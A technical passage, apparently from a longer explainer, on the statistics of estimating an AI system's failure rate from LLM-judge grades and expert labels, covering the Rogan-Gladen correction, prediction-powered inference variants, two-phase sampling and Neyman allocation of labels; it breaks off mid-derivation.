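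The random labels already give a direct estimate of the failure rate, about five failures in 5,000 transcripts. The correction uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors, then infers the failure rate from a small difference between two much larger numbers.

Even with the best split of the budget, about 9,060 labels and 94,000 grades, this method is less accurate than direct counting. Its standard error is 0.12 points, against 0.032 if the company spends the whole budget on labels and counts them directly. To reach a standard error of 0.01 points, a tenth of the failure rate, the company would need about 1.26 million calibration labels even if grades were free and unlimited, compared with about 100,000 labels for direct counting.

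The exchange rate depends on how common failures are. The table assumes free grades and randomly drawn calibration labels.

| True failure rate | Calibration labels needed to match one label counted directly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.6 |
| 0.01% | 125 |

For rare failures the figure is roughly f/(θJ²), the number of false alarms per true failure divided by J². With known error rates, a grade was worth 0.073 of a label and cost 0.01, so the judge seemed to save money. But learning the error rates costs more than the judge saves.

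Rahme and colleagues found the same effect in disease surveys. They considered a condition with a prevalence somewhere below 10%. When the test's sensitivity and specificity were both exactly 90%, testing 1,473 people was enough for an interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points to contain the true prevalence with 95% probability on average. When they assumed instead that both figures lay somewhere between 90% and 100%, the probability fell to 62%, even though the test was never worse and usually better. Nearly all of the loss came from uncertainty about the specificity. When only the sensitivity was uncertain, between 85% and 95%, the probability was 94.7%.

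In a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among pregnant women in Quebec, the evidence on the test's accuracy came from 68 infected women, 65 of whom had tested positive, and 22 uninfected women, who had all tested negative. Under one interpretation of these results, a survey needed about 580 women to estimate the prevalence to within 5 percentage points. Even 2,000 women were not enough under a slightly more cautious interpretation, because testing more women whose infection status is unknown reveals little about how often the test is wrong.

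### Where the correction still pays

When failures are common, the correction can save labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the range of true failure rates in which the correction beats a direct count that uses the same number of labels, assuming the judge's grades are free. For the company's judge, the range is 1.4% to 88%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.07%, a fourteenth of its current value, for the correction to match a direct count. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right more than 85% of the time for there to be any failure rate at which the correction does as well as a direct count.

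Real judges often fall outside the favorable range. The researchers tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes on which of two chatbot answers is better, using comparisons that involved the model Alpaca-13B. None fell within the range, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did fall within it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. Choi and colleagues' finding that only 6 of 56 pairings saved any labels also suggests that suitable judges are uncommon. Users disagree about which answer is better, so the poor results on Chatbot Arena may partly reflect noise in the votes used as the truth.

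The correction can also be worthwhile when failures are rare, if calibration items cost almost nothing. Suppose the company has some known failures and a large stock of transcripts that it knows to be good without an expert's review, for example from tasks whose results a program can check. It could then spend its whole budget on grades, half for the known transcripts and half for the unknown ones. The standard error would be about 0.023 points, compared with 0.032 from labels alone. This works only if the judge flags the known good transcripts at the same rate as ordinary good ones, which is doubtful if they come from unusually simple tasks.

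The review is necessary even though 99.9% of the company's transcripts are good. If the company skipped it and treated a random batch as all good, the share flagged in that batch would estimate q, not f. Subtracting that share from the flagged rate would give a corrected failure rate near zero, whatever the true rate.

In the remaining case, the company measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for many later batches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes this the main argument for the correction. Its simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed and used a test set in which half the answers were right. The share of right answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across this range. Three alternatives, including the one used in prediction-powered inference, became biased as the shares in the two sets diverged,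 because they assume that the share of right answers, or its relation to the grades, is the same in both. The correction assumes only that the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers are the same in both sets.

For the company, reuse would have to go on for a long time. Matching the precision of 10,000 direct labels takes about 126,000 calibration labels, so the investment pays only if the error rates hold for more than a dozen estimates. Every one of those estimates would share the same calibration error. And if the false positive rate drifted up by only a tenth of a point, the corrected failure rate would roughly double. (Carrying error rates over from one AI model to another is riskier still.)

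### Dividing calibration labels between failures and good items

Someone who can choose the mix of calibration items can lower the variance at no extra cost in labels. Minimizing the last two terms of the variance formula for a fixed total gives

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} = \frac{(1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}}{\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

A class should get more labels when it makes up more of the population or when the judge's verdicts on it vary more.

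*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a version that does not require knowing θ. It assumes that both error rates are small, uses the flagged rate in place of θ and sets n₀/n₁ to about (1/q − 1)√(f/(1 − s)). The procedure first estimates the two error rates from a pilot of, for example, ten labeled items of each class. It then calculates the ratio and allocates the remaining labels accordingly.

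The researchers tested this in a simulation of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items, 200 calibration labels and 21 values of the true accuracy from 0 to 1. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy. Intervals were shorter with the pilot-based split than with 100 labels for each class. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the variance formula implies that the rule puts about 150 of the 200 labels on right answers and shortens the interval by roughly 13%.

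The gain nearly disappears when failures are rare. With 5,000 calibration labels, the exact formula gives a mix of about 15 failures and 4,985 good transcripts. A random draw contains about five failures, and the better mix lowers the standard error only from 0.160 to 0.159 points. An equal split would raise it to 0.22. The approximate rule gives about 168 failures, because the company's flagged rate is eleven times its failure rate, but the standard error is still only 0.162.

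The allocation rule counts only the labels used for calibration, not the reviews needed to find items of each class. If 0.1% of transcripts are failures, finding the ten needed for the pilot takes about 10,000 random reviews, which is the company's entire budget. Searching only flagged transcripts would take far fewer reviews, but it would find only failures the judge caught, so the estimated sensitivity would be 100%.

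### When correcting makes the estimate worse

Epidemiologists have warned for years against applying the correction automatically. Fiedler cites an analysis by Greiner (2003), backed by simulations, in which the corrected estimate could have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. The correction reduces bias but increases variance, which makes the estimate worse if there was little bias to remove.

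The warning matters little for the company's own judge, because the raw count is so far off that the corrected estimate is more accurate after about 130 calibration labels, given a rough idea of the sensitivity. It applies fully to the stricter judge, whose errors happen to cancel. Half a million of that judge's raw grades give an estimate with almost no bias and a standard error of 0.0045 points, and correcting it with 5,000 calibration labels raises the standard error to 0.022 points. But the company can't tell from the grades alone that the errors cancel, and the corrected estimate, unlike the raw one, stays centered on the truth if the failure rate changes. The corrected estimate is also twice as precise as counting failures among the 5,000 labels.

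*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ranks six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena and checks, over 100 random splits of the data, how often the estimated order exactly matches the order from human votes.

| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Exact ranking from raw grades | Exact ranking after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
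| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw grades already ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a correction estimated from a tenth of the data mainly added noise. With four times as many calibration labels, the correction helped, though the raw ranking also got worse, probably because fewer comparisons were left for ranking. Even where the correction removed the bias, the win-rate estimates were imprecise. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the data used for calibration, the average 95% interval was between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

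A weak judge makes the corrected estimate noisier. Fiedler credits Lang and Reiczigel with showing that its variance grows as 1/J². The company's J of 0.89 multiplies the variance by only 1.26, but a J of 0.09 multiplies it by more than 100. J was roughly 0.09 when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and its raw score was 69.9%. The corrected estimate was 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 100%.

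Fiedler replies that the instability comes from the Rogan–Gladen formula and is not inherent in the problem. A variant of prediction-powered inference called PPI++ starts from the average of the accurate labels and uses the grades only to adjust it, giving them less weight when they predict the truth less well. With the same calibration labels and the same poor judge, PPI++ estimated the accuracy at 80.6%, with an interval from 75.5% to 85.5%. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the calibration labels are a random sample of the same population, even basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Fiedler still advises against relying on a different estimator to make up for a poor judge. When J is near zero, PPI++ gets nearly all of its precision from the accurate labels, so spending money on grades adds very little.

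## Adding accurate labels to a random part of the sample

The company's 5,000 calibration labels already provide a direct count of failures. A better estimate starts from that count and uses the cheap grades to adjust it. The company grades a large random sample of transcripts, has experts label a random part of it, and combines the grades with the labels. Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling, or double sampling.

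### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Jerzy Neyman described the design in 1938 for surveys of people. Interviewers first record a trait that is cheap to measure on a large sample, to estimate the size of each group in the population. They then measure a more expensive trait on a smaller sample from each group. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein adapted the idea to yes/no data, with an expensive classifier that is always right and a cheap one that makes mistakes. He also worked out how many measurements of each kind to take on a given budget, a result that AI researchers working on the same question today are partly rediscovering.

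People who run computer simulations also developed a similar estimator. They track the quantity they want to estimate and a related one, called a control variate, whose true average they already know. If the control variate's average in their runs differs from its true average, they adjust their estimate of the other quantity accordingly. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) connects prediction-powered inference (PPI) to this technique. In PPI, the judge's grade is the control variate, and its average can be estimated cheaply from a large graded sample.

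Chaganty and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to automatic scores for machine-written text, such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, call it essentially equivalent to prediction-powered inference (PPI) and note that it improved data efficiency by only about 10% with the metrics of the time. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named PPI in a 2023 paper in *Science*. PPI++, published the same year, added a weight that controls how much the noisy measurements count.

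### An example with ten transcripts

Suppose a judge grades ten transcripts and an expert labels five of them, chosen at random.

| Transcripts | Judge's grade | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | flagged | failure |
| 3 | flagged | good |
| 4 | flagged | none |
| 5 and 6 | passed | good |
| 7 to 10 | passed | none |

In truth transcript 4 is also a failure and the last four are good, so the failure rate is 30%. The basic PPI estimate takes three steps:

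1. The judge flags four of the ten transcripts, or 40%.
2. Among the five labeled transcripts, the judge flags three (60%) and the expert finds two failures (40%). The judge is therefore 20 points too high on this batch.
3. Subtracting 20 points from 40% gives an estimate of 20%.

The same calculation can start from the failure rate in the expert's labels, which is 40%. The labeled batch has a higher share of flagged transcripts than the whole sample (60% against 40%), so it probably has a higher share of failures too. Basic PPI lowers the estimate by the full 20-point difference, to 20%.

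That adjustment is too large, because a flag doesn't always mean a failure. Two thirds of the labeled flags were failures and none of the labeled passes were, so 20 points too many flags suggests about 13.3 points too many failures. Lowering 40% by that amount gives 26.7%. Grouping the transcripts by flag gives the same answer. Of every ten transcripts, four are flagged and six pass, and if two thirds of the flagged ones and none of the others are failures, that makes 2.67 failures in ten.

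This smaller adjustment is PPI++. In general,

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labeled}})$$

where ȳ is the share of labeled transcripts that are failures, the two ḡ terms are the flagged rates in the whole sample and in the labeled part, and λ is the weight. Because the expert labels a random part of the sample, the two flagged rates are equal on average. Any fixed weight therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, however bad the judge is. (Estimating the weight from the same labels introduces a small bias that fades as the sample grows.)

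### Why the weight matters

The Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same formula. When s and f are estimated from the labeled batch, the flagged rate in that batch equals f + Jȳ exactly. Substituting this into (q − f)/J gives ȳ, the estimate from labels alone, plus 1/J times the difference in flagged rates. Rogan–Gladen, basic PPI, PPI++ and the labels-only estimate therefore differ only in the weight they give that difference.

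| Method | Weight λ | Estimate for the ten transcripts | Company's standard error, 5,000 labels and 500,000 grades (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 40% | 0.045 |
| PPI++ | 0.67 for the ten transcripts, 0.083 for the company | 26.7% | 0.043 |
| Basic PPI | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.5 for the ten transcripts, 1.12 for the company | 10% | 0.16 |

When there are far more grades than labels, the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance is the covariance of truth and grade divided by the variance of the grade. For yes/no grades, Chen and colleagues show that this weight equals the share of flagged items that are failures minus the share of passed items that are failures. The weight for the company's judge is 0.083 because only about one in twelve flagged items is a real failure.

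This also explains why basic PPI beats Rogan–Gladen. The variance plotted against the weight is a parabola with its lowest point at the best weight. The best weight is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1. Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, can't be less than 1 if the judge is better than chance. Basic PPI's weight is exactly 1, so it is always at least as close to the best weight as Rogan–Gladen's is. Chen and colleagues prove that the two variances are equal only when the judge is perfect. Using labels alone means a weight of 0, so basic PPI beats it only if the best weight is above one half, which usually requires most flags to be right.

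In the lay summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chen and colleagues say more cautiously that this kind of calibration is "often, though not always" more reliable. One exception is reusing old labels from a batch with a different failure rate, which can bias PPI.

Chen and colleagues also show that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible large-sample variance for yes/no grades. A straight line can exactly represent the failure rate at both values of a yes/no grade, but it may fit badly when grades have more than two values. In one simulation, the judge sorted items into categories 1, 2 and 3, while the true average quality in the top category ranged from 3 to 9. PPI++ intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, but estimating a separate average for each category gave narrower intervals.

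Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. There were three sets of comparisons, each between Claude Opus 4 and one other model. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Average width (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| Basic PPI | 35 to 44 |
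| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

Each set had only 414 to 494 votes, so a tenth is about 41 to 49 labels. By the standard formula, those labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The ranking of the methods fits the theory, but the judges seem to have added little or nothing to the human votes in this test.

### The variance and the best split

The variance of PPI++ follows from dividing each transcript's true score into two parts. One is the part that the grade predicts linearly, which accounts for a share ρ² of the variance. (This is the squared correlation that served earlier as the exchange rate between grades and labels.) The other is the remainder, with a share of 1 − ρ². The company can average the predicted part over all N graded transcripts but can observe the remainder only on the n labeled ones. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

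$$\text{variance} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

Buying more grades shrinks only the second term. Even with unlimited grades, the estimate is only as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels without grades.

To find the best split, multiply the bracket by the cost, n + cN:

$$(1-\rho^2) + c\rho^2 + \rho^2\,\frac{n}{N} + c(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{N}{n}$$

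Labeling a larger share of the transcripts raises the third term and lowers the fourth. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best share to label:

$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho^2)}{\rho^2}}$$

At this share, the budget needed to match the precision of labels alone, as a fraction of what the labels alone would cost, is

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{c\rho^2}\right)^2$$

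The company can check an existing split by comparing the share of the money spent on labels with the share of the variance that comes from the label term. The two shares are equal at the best split. If labels take 40% of the money but the label term accounts for 90% of the variance, the company should buy more labels and fewer grades.

A mixture beats labels alone only if the fraction above is below 1. That requires √(1−ρ²) < 1 − √(cρ²). Squaring both sides and simplifying gives 2√(cρ²) < (1 + c)ρ², and therefore

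$$\rho^2 > \frac{4c}{(1+c)^2}$$

At a price ratio of 0.01, the threshold is 3.9%, almost four times the 1% that applies when the company knows the judge's error rates exactly.

The table shows the budget that the best mixture needs, as a percentage of the budget for labels alone.

| ρ² | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 | Free grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.073 | 100% (labels alone) | 97.9% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
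| 0.2 | 100% (labels alone) | 88.2% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 60.5% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.3% | 28.8% | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.95 | 28.3% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

When ρ² is low, making grades cheaper hardly helps, because nearly all of the money goes to labels. Improving the judge helps much more. At ρ² = 0.5 and c = 0.01, making grades free saves another 10.5 percentage points of the budget, while raising ρ² to 0.8 saves almost 32.

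### A common failure and a rare one

For the earlier example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, grading an assistant that fails 30% of the time, ρ² is 0.60 and the best share to label is 8.2%. The budget of 10,000 buys about 8,900 labels and 109,000 grades, which reduces the standard error to 0.33 percentage points, from 0.46 with 10,000 labels alone. The company could match the precision of 10,000 labels for half the money, with about 4,500 labels and 55,000 grades.

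The exact share matters little in this case. Labeling 5% of the graded transcripts would take 52% of the labels-only budget, and labeling 20% would take 55%, compared with 51% at the optimum.

The company's own judge has a lower false positive rate, but the failure it checks for is much rarer, so ρ² is only 0.073. The best share to label is 36%, which means buying about 9,730 labels and 27,400 grades. The standard error falls from 0.0316 to 0.0313 points, equivalent to saving 2% of the budget. In practice the saving is closer to 1.5%, because the company has to estimate the weight from only about nine correctly flagged failures among its labels.

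Because there is so little to gain, a bad split can easily be worse than using labels alone. If the company labeled 5% of the graded transcripts, which works well for the common failure, it would need 12% more money than with labels alone for the same precision. Spending half the budget on grades is worse still, giving a standard error of 0.043 points even with the best weight.

For a rare failure, ρ² is roughly the judge's sensitivity times the fraction of its flags that are correct. For the company, this is 0.90 × 0.083, or about 0.074. At this sensitivity and price, a mixture helps only when more than about one flag in 23 is correct. If fewer than about one in 2,000 transcripts were failures, no mixture would beat labels alone.

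The company's bill would halve if the judge's false positive rate fell to about 0.044%, less than a twentieth of the current rate. With the same judge but a more common failure, a mixture would cost 68% of the labels-only budget at a failure rate of 1% and 29% at a failure rate of 10%.

### Raw verdicts and the all-labels policy

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a similar rule that uses the judge's verdicts as they are, with a weight of 1. Let V be the variance of the accurate label and M the mean squared difference between label and grade, which for yes/no grades is simply the share of items the judge gets wrong. Their Proposition 1 recommends labeling a random share of

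$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,M}{V-M}} \quad\text{if}\quad M < \frac{V}{1+c}$$

and labeling everything otherwise. This is the earlier formula with 1 − M/V in place of ρ².

For the common failure, M is 0.10 and V is 0.21, so the rule is to label 9.5% of the transcripts. This takes 58% of the labels-only budget, compared with 51% for the weighted estimate. For the company's rare failure, the judge is wrong on 1.009% of transcripts, so M is about ten times V, which is 0.0999%. The rule is then to label every transcript, and using the raw verdicts doesn't reduce the budget.

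The company recovers the small saving of 2% if it first converts the verdicts into calibrated probabilities. The judge's verdicts carry as much information as before, but a flag now counts as 0.083 of a failure instead of a whole one, and a pass counts as 0.0001. With these values, M equals (1 − ρ²)V, and Proposition 1 gives the same share as the PPI++ formula.

The two thresholds still differ. For calibrated grades, the condition in Proposition 1 amounts to ρ² > c/(1 + c), which is 0.99% at a price ratio of 0.01, not 3.9%. The difference arises because Angelopoulos and colleagues charge for a cheap grade on every item, even under the policy of labeling everything. Their condition tells a user when to label less than everything, given that the grades are already paid for. Someone who can skip the judge altogether needs the higher threshold. (When they later compare their policies with a labels-only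 baseline, Angelopoulos and colleagues drop this charge.)

Between the two thresholds, the rule recommends a mixture that is worse than labels alone. The loss is at most a fraction c of the budget, which is 1% at the company's price ratio. The loss would matter if a cheap grade cost a quarter as much as a label. With ρ² = 0.3, the recommended mixture would then cost 23% more than labels alone.

### The factor-of-two ceiling

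Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes/no grades, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than the weighted PPI estimate, provided that the labels are a random sample and the method uses only the judge's grades and the labels, not the content of the items. Even when grades cost nothing, any such method can therefore increase the effective number of labels by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

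Dorner and colleagues then show that this factor is at most 2 whenever the judge is right at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model it is judging. For example, if the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right between 50% and 90% of the time, ρ² can't exceed one half. They present this as the situation at the frontier, where new models are often better than any available judge.

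The condition means that the ceiling applies to every judge that agrees with the experts no more often than a grader that approves every answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, that grader agrees with the experts 90% of the time, so the ceiling applies to every judge with 90% agreement or less.

This makes the ceiling hard to exceed when the system is reliable. Approving all of the company's transcripts would be right 99.9% of the time, while its judge is right 98.99% of the time. The company's judge is also far below the ceiling, since its ρ² of 0.073 multiplies the effective number of labels by only 1.08. A judge that caught every failure and raised one false alarm for each would multiply it by almost 2, but the cost of grades would offset part of the gain. At c = 0.01, the company would save 39.5% of its budget instead of half.

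Dorner and colleagues also prove that at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, a judge can be unbiased and still save no expert labels. For example, a judge that flagged one in a thousand of the company's transcripts at random would have the right flagged rate and agree with the experts 99.8% of the time.

The limit is higher when the judge is stronger than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the effective number of accurate labels by at most 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could in theory quadruple it. But the gains that Dorner and colleagues calculated from real data were much smaller. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The factor stayed below 2 except when the leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4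 judged Llama 3 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

All of these models are now old, but the theorem depends on the judge's strength relative to the model, not on how advanced either is. The theorem applies less to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because a judge that couldn't do the task itself could still be right more often than the model.

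A judge can also help more if it outputs a confidence score. Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes/no grades with the probability it assigned to each answer. The savings increased for every model tested. The savings factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which scores about 5% lower than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge. For the company, confidence scores could separate the few flags that are probably right from the many that probably aren't.

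In a later revision, Dorner and colleagues state that their optimality result covers only labels drawn at random. It does not apply when researchers use the judge's verdicts to choose which transcripts to label.

### Choosing a label share in practice

Evaluators often label a fixed small share of their data, such as 5% or 10%, which can be far from the best split. For example, Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, graded the answers of five AI systems to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 supplied the accurate labels, at 16 times the price of a judge's score. With 5% of the answers labeled, about 90% of the variance came from uncertainty about how the judge's scores relate to the labels.

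At this price ratio, labeling 5% of the answers spends about 44% of the money on labels, which is too little if labels account for 90% of the variance. Landesberg and Narayan give what they call a Square Root Law for balancing the two sources of uncertainty. Applying the formula for the best share to their figures, and treating each system separately, gives a label share of about 17% of the answers. This would cost about a quarter less than labeling 5% for the same precision.

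That calculation assumes that the variance divides as neatly as it does in PPI++. Landesberg and Narayan use a more flexible method that fits a rising curve from the judge's scores to the labels and can also account for the answer's length. They also reuse one calibration for several systems, so each label serves more than one system, which would push the best share above 17%.

With accurate labels on only 5% of the sample, Landesberg and Narayan's method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order, at one fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. Ranking is easier than estimating a rate when the systems differ a lot, and these included one that was deliberately unhelpful. Reusing the calibration failed for that system, overestimating its quality by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new system with a small random sample of labels, and recalibrating or withholding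 the estimate if the average error isn't close to zero.

### More than two graders

A company may have several graders available, such as a small model, a large one and a large one that reasons at length before answering. Cowen-Breen and colleagues extend PPI++ to this case with a method called MultiPPI. The user lists the combinations of graders that could grade the same item and the price of each combination. An optimization program then chooses how many items each combination should grade and how much weight each score should get, while staying within the budget and keeping the estimate unbiased.

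One possible result is a cascade in which experts and the large judge label a few items, both judges label more, and the small judge alone labels a great many. The small judge's average then corrects the large judge's average, which corrects the experts' count.

The best cascade sometimes leaves out an available judge. Suppose the company could also use a careful judge that costs a tenth as much as a label, catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 0.05% of good transcripts. Its ρ² is about 0.62, and combining its grades with labels takes only 75% of the labels-only budget, even though each grade costs ten times as much as one from the original judge. Now suppose the company adds the original judge as a third tier, which grades every transcript while the careful judge grades a random part. If the two judges' errors are independent, the required budget rises to 76%, because the original judge's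 grades contribute too little to justify their low price.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that if the user knows how much the graders' scores vary and how strongly they correlate, no other method has a smaller worst-case mean squared error on the same budget. In practice, the user has to estimate these from a small initial sample or from earlier labeled data, which makes the allocation somewhat worse. The method had lower errors than the alternatives the researchers tried in three sets of experiments, which used judges of different sizes, judges that reasoned for different lengths of time, and judges that debated one another.

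They also report that MultiPPI relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget was small and used better, more expensive ones as the budget grew. This doesn't follow from the basic theory. With a single budget and known correlations, doubling the budget doubles the number of each type of measurement, apart from rounding. The shift probably comes from something that doesn't grow with the budget, such as a fixed supply of accurate labels. If a company pays for labels and grades out of the same budget, its best mix of judges probably won't change much as it spends more.

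## Choosing which items get an accurate label

When the company labels a random sample of its transcripts, about 99 of every 100 labels go to transcripts that the judge passed, and only about one in 10,000 of those is a failure. A flagged transcript is about 800 times as likely to be a failure. The company can do much better by basing each transcript's chance of getting a label on the judge's grade, as long as it corrects for the uneven selection afterwards.

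### Undoing uneven selection

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 transcripts and flags 20. An expert labels all 20 and finds 8 failures. The expert also labels a random 98 of the 980 that passed and finds one failure. Nine of the 118 labeled transcripts are failures, or 7.6%, but that figure is far too high as an estimate for all 1,000 because the expert labeled every flagged transcript and only a tenth of the others. The one failure among the passed transcripts had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it counts as ten. The corrected estimate is (8 + 10)/1,000, or 1.8%.

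The factor of ten is an inverse-probability weight, one divided by the item's chance of selection. If item i has a chance πᵢ of getting a label and its true score is yᵢ, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{labeled } i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each item contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is yᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how uneven the probabilities are, as long as the company knows them and none is zero.

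Angelopoulos and colleagues use a version that starts from the cheap grade gᵢ and applies the weights only to its errors. Every item contributes gᵢ, and a labeled item also contributes (yᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ. When all items have the same chance of being labeled, this is basic PPI.

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem, because doctors tend to confirm a diagnosis only in people who screened positive. Treating those people as a random sample produces verification bias. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared ways of removing it, including weighting and imputation, which fills in a predicted status for the people nobody verified. They preferred a semiparametric efficient estimator, from the same family as Angelopoulos and colleagues' estimator, because it was more robust than the alternatives and about as precise, and they applied it to depression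 among adolescents. If selection depends only on a yes/no flag, the choice of estimator hardly matters, since every sensible method averages the two groups' failure rates, weighted by group size.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose we have a fixed number of labels, n, to divide between flagged and passed transcripts. Let W be a group's share of all transcripts, S the standard deviation of the true scores within it, and m the number of labels it gets. The group adds W²S²/m to the variance of the estimate, and one more label there lowers the variance by about W²S²/m². If that reduction is larger in one group than in the other, moving a label to that group lowers the total variance. The reductions are therefore equal at the best split, so each group gets labels in proportion to WS. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The resulting variance is the square of the sum of the WS terms, divided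 by n.

| Group | Share of transcripts | Failure rate within group | Standard deviation | WS | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.089% | 8.3% | 0.275 | 0.0030 | 23% |
| Passed | 98.911% | 0.010% | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 77% |

A flagged transcript is 27 times as likely to get a label as a passed one, but most labels still go to passed transcripts because there are so many more of them.

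For yes/no scores, WS is the square root of a product: the share of all transcripts that are failures in that group, times the share that are good transcripts in it. This gives √(sθ × f(1−θ)) for the flagged group and √((1−s)θ × (1−f)(1−θ)) for the passed group. Both contain the factor √(θ(1−θ)), which is also the standard deviation for a random sample. When grades are free, the variance is therefore smaller than with the same number of random labels by a factor of

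$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{(1-s)(1-f)}+\sqrt{sf}\right)^2} \approx \frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{1-s}+\sqrt{sf}\right)^2}$$

where the approximation holds for a small false positive rate. The failure rate has dropped out. A judge that cuts the variance sixfold for a failure rate of 1% will also do so for a rate of 0.001%, whereas the benefit of random labeling fades as failures get rarer.

For the company, the factor is 6.0, compared with 1.08 from free grades when the items to label are chosen at random. The table shows how the factor changes with the judge.

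| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Gain with random labels, θ = 0.1% | Gain with Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.02 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.08 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 1% | 1.09 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.10 | 25 |

At 90% sensitivity the gain can't exceed 10, even if the judge never raises a false alarm. The judge passes the other tenth of the failures, and the company can only count these by labeling passed transcripts at random. Halving the company's false positive rate would raise the gain from 6.0 to 6.8, while halving its misses would raise it to 9.8. False alarms made the judge nearly useless when the company chose transcripts to label at random. Once it labels flagged transcripts heavily, it can separate the false alarms from the failures directly, and a few thousand extra false alarms only add to the labeling bill.

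A judge that outputs a score instead of a verdict can help with the misses too. Suppose the score picks out 2% of all transcripts, among those that passed, as borderline, and half of the missed failures are among them. Splitting the passed group in two and applying the same rule raises the gain from 6.0 to 8.3. (Pinterest goes further and gives each piece of content its own chance of review, based on a model's score.)

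### Paying for the grades

Neyman allocation takes the number of labels as given and ignores the cost of grading. Proposition 2 of Angelopoulos and colleagues drops both restrictions and finds the policy with the smallest error for a total budget. Let u(x) be the expected squared difference between grade and label for items like x. The policy labels such an item with probability

$$\pi(x) = \min\left(\gamma\sqrt{u(x)},\; 1\right)$$

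so an item's chance of a label rises with the typical size of the judge's error on it, up to certainty. The constant γ depends on a threshold τ, above which every item gets a label:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{c + P(\sqrt{u} > \tau)}{V - E\left[u \text{ where } \sqrt{u} \le \tau\right]}}$$

Here V is the variance of the accurate label, P is a share of all items, and E is an average over all items that counts those above the threshold as zero. If this γ would give an item below the threshold a probability above 1 of getting an accurate label, 1/τ replaces it. There is no formula for the best τ, but a computer can find it by trying a range of values.

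The cap at 1 matters when failures are rare. Without it, the rule would give each of the company's flagged transcripts a 321% chance of getting a label. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that an earlier rule of this kind, by Zrnic and Candès, did not account for the cap.

With only two groups, the company can derive its policy directly. It labels every flagged transcript and a share π of the passed ones. The average cost per graded transcript, in units of one label, is

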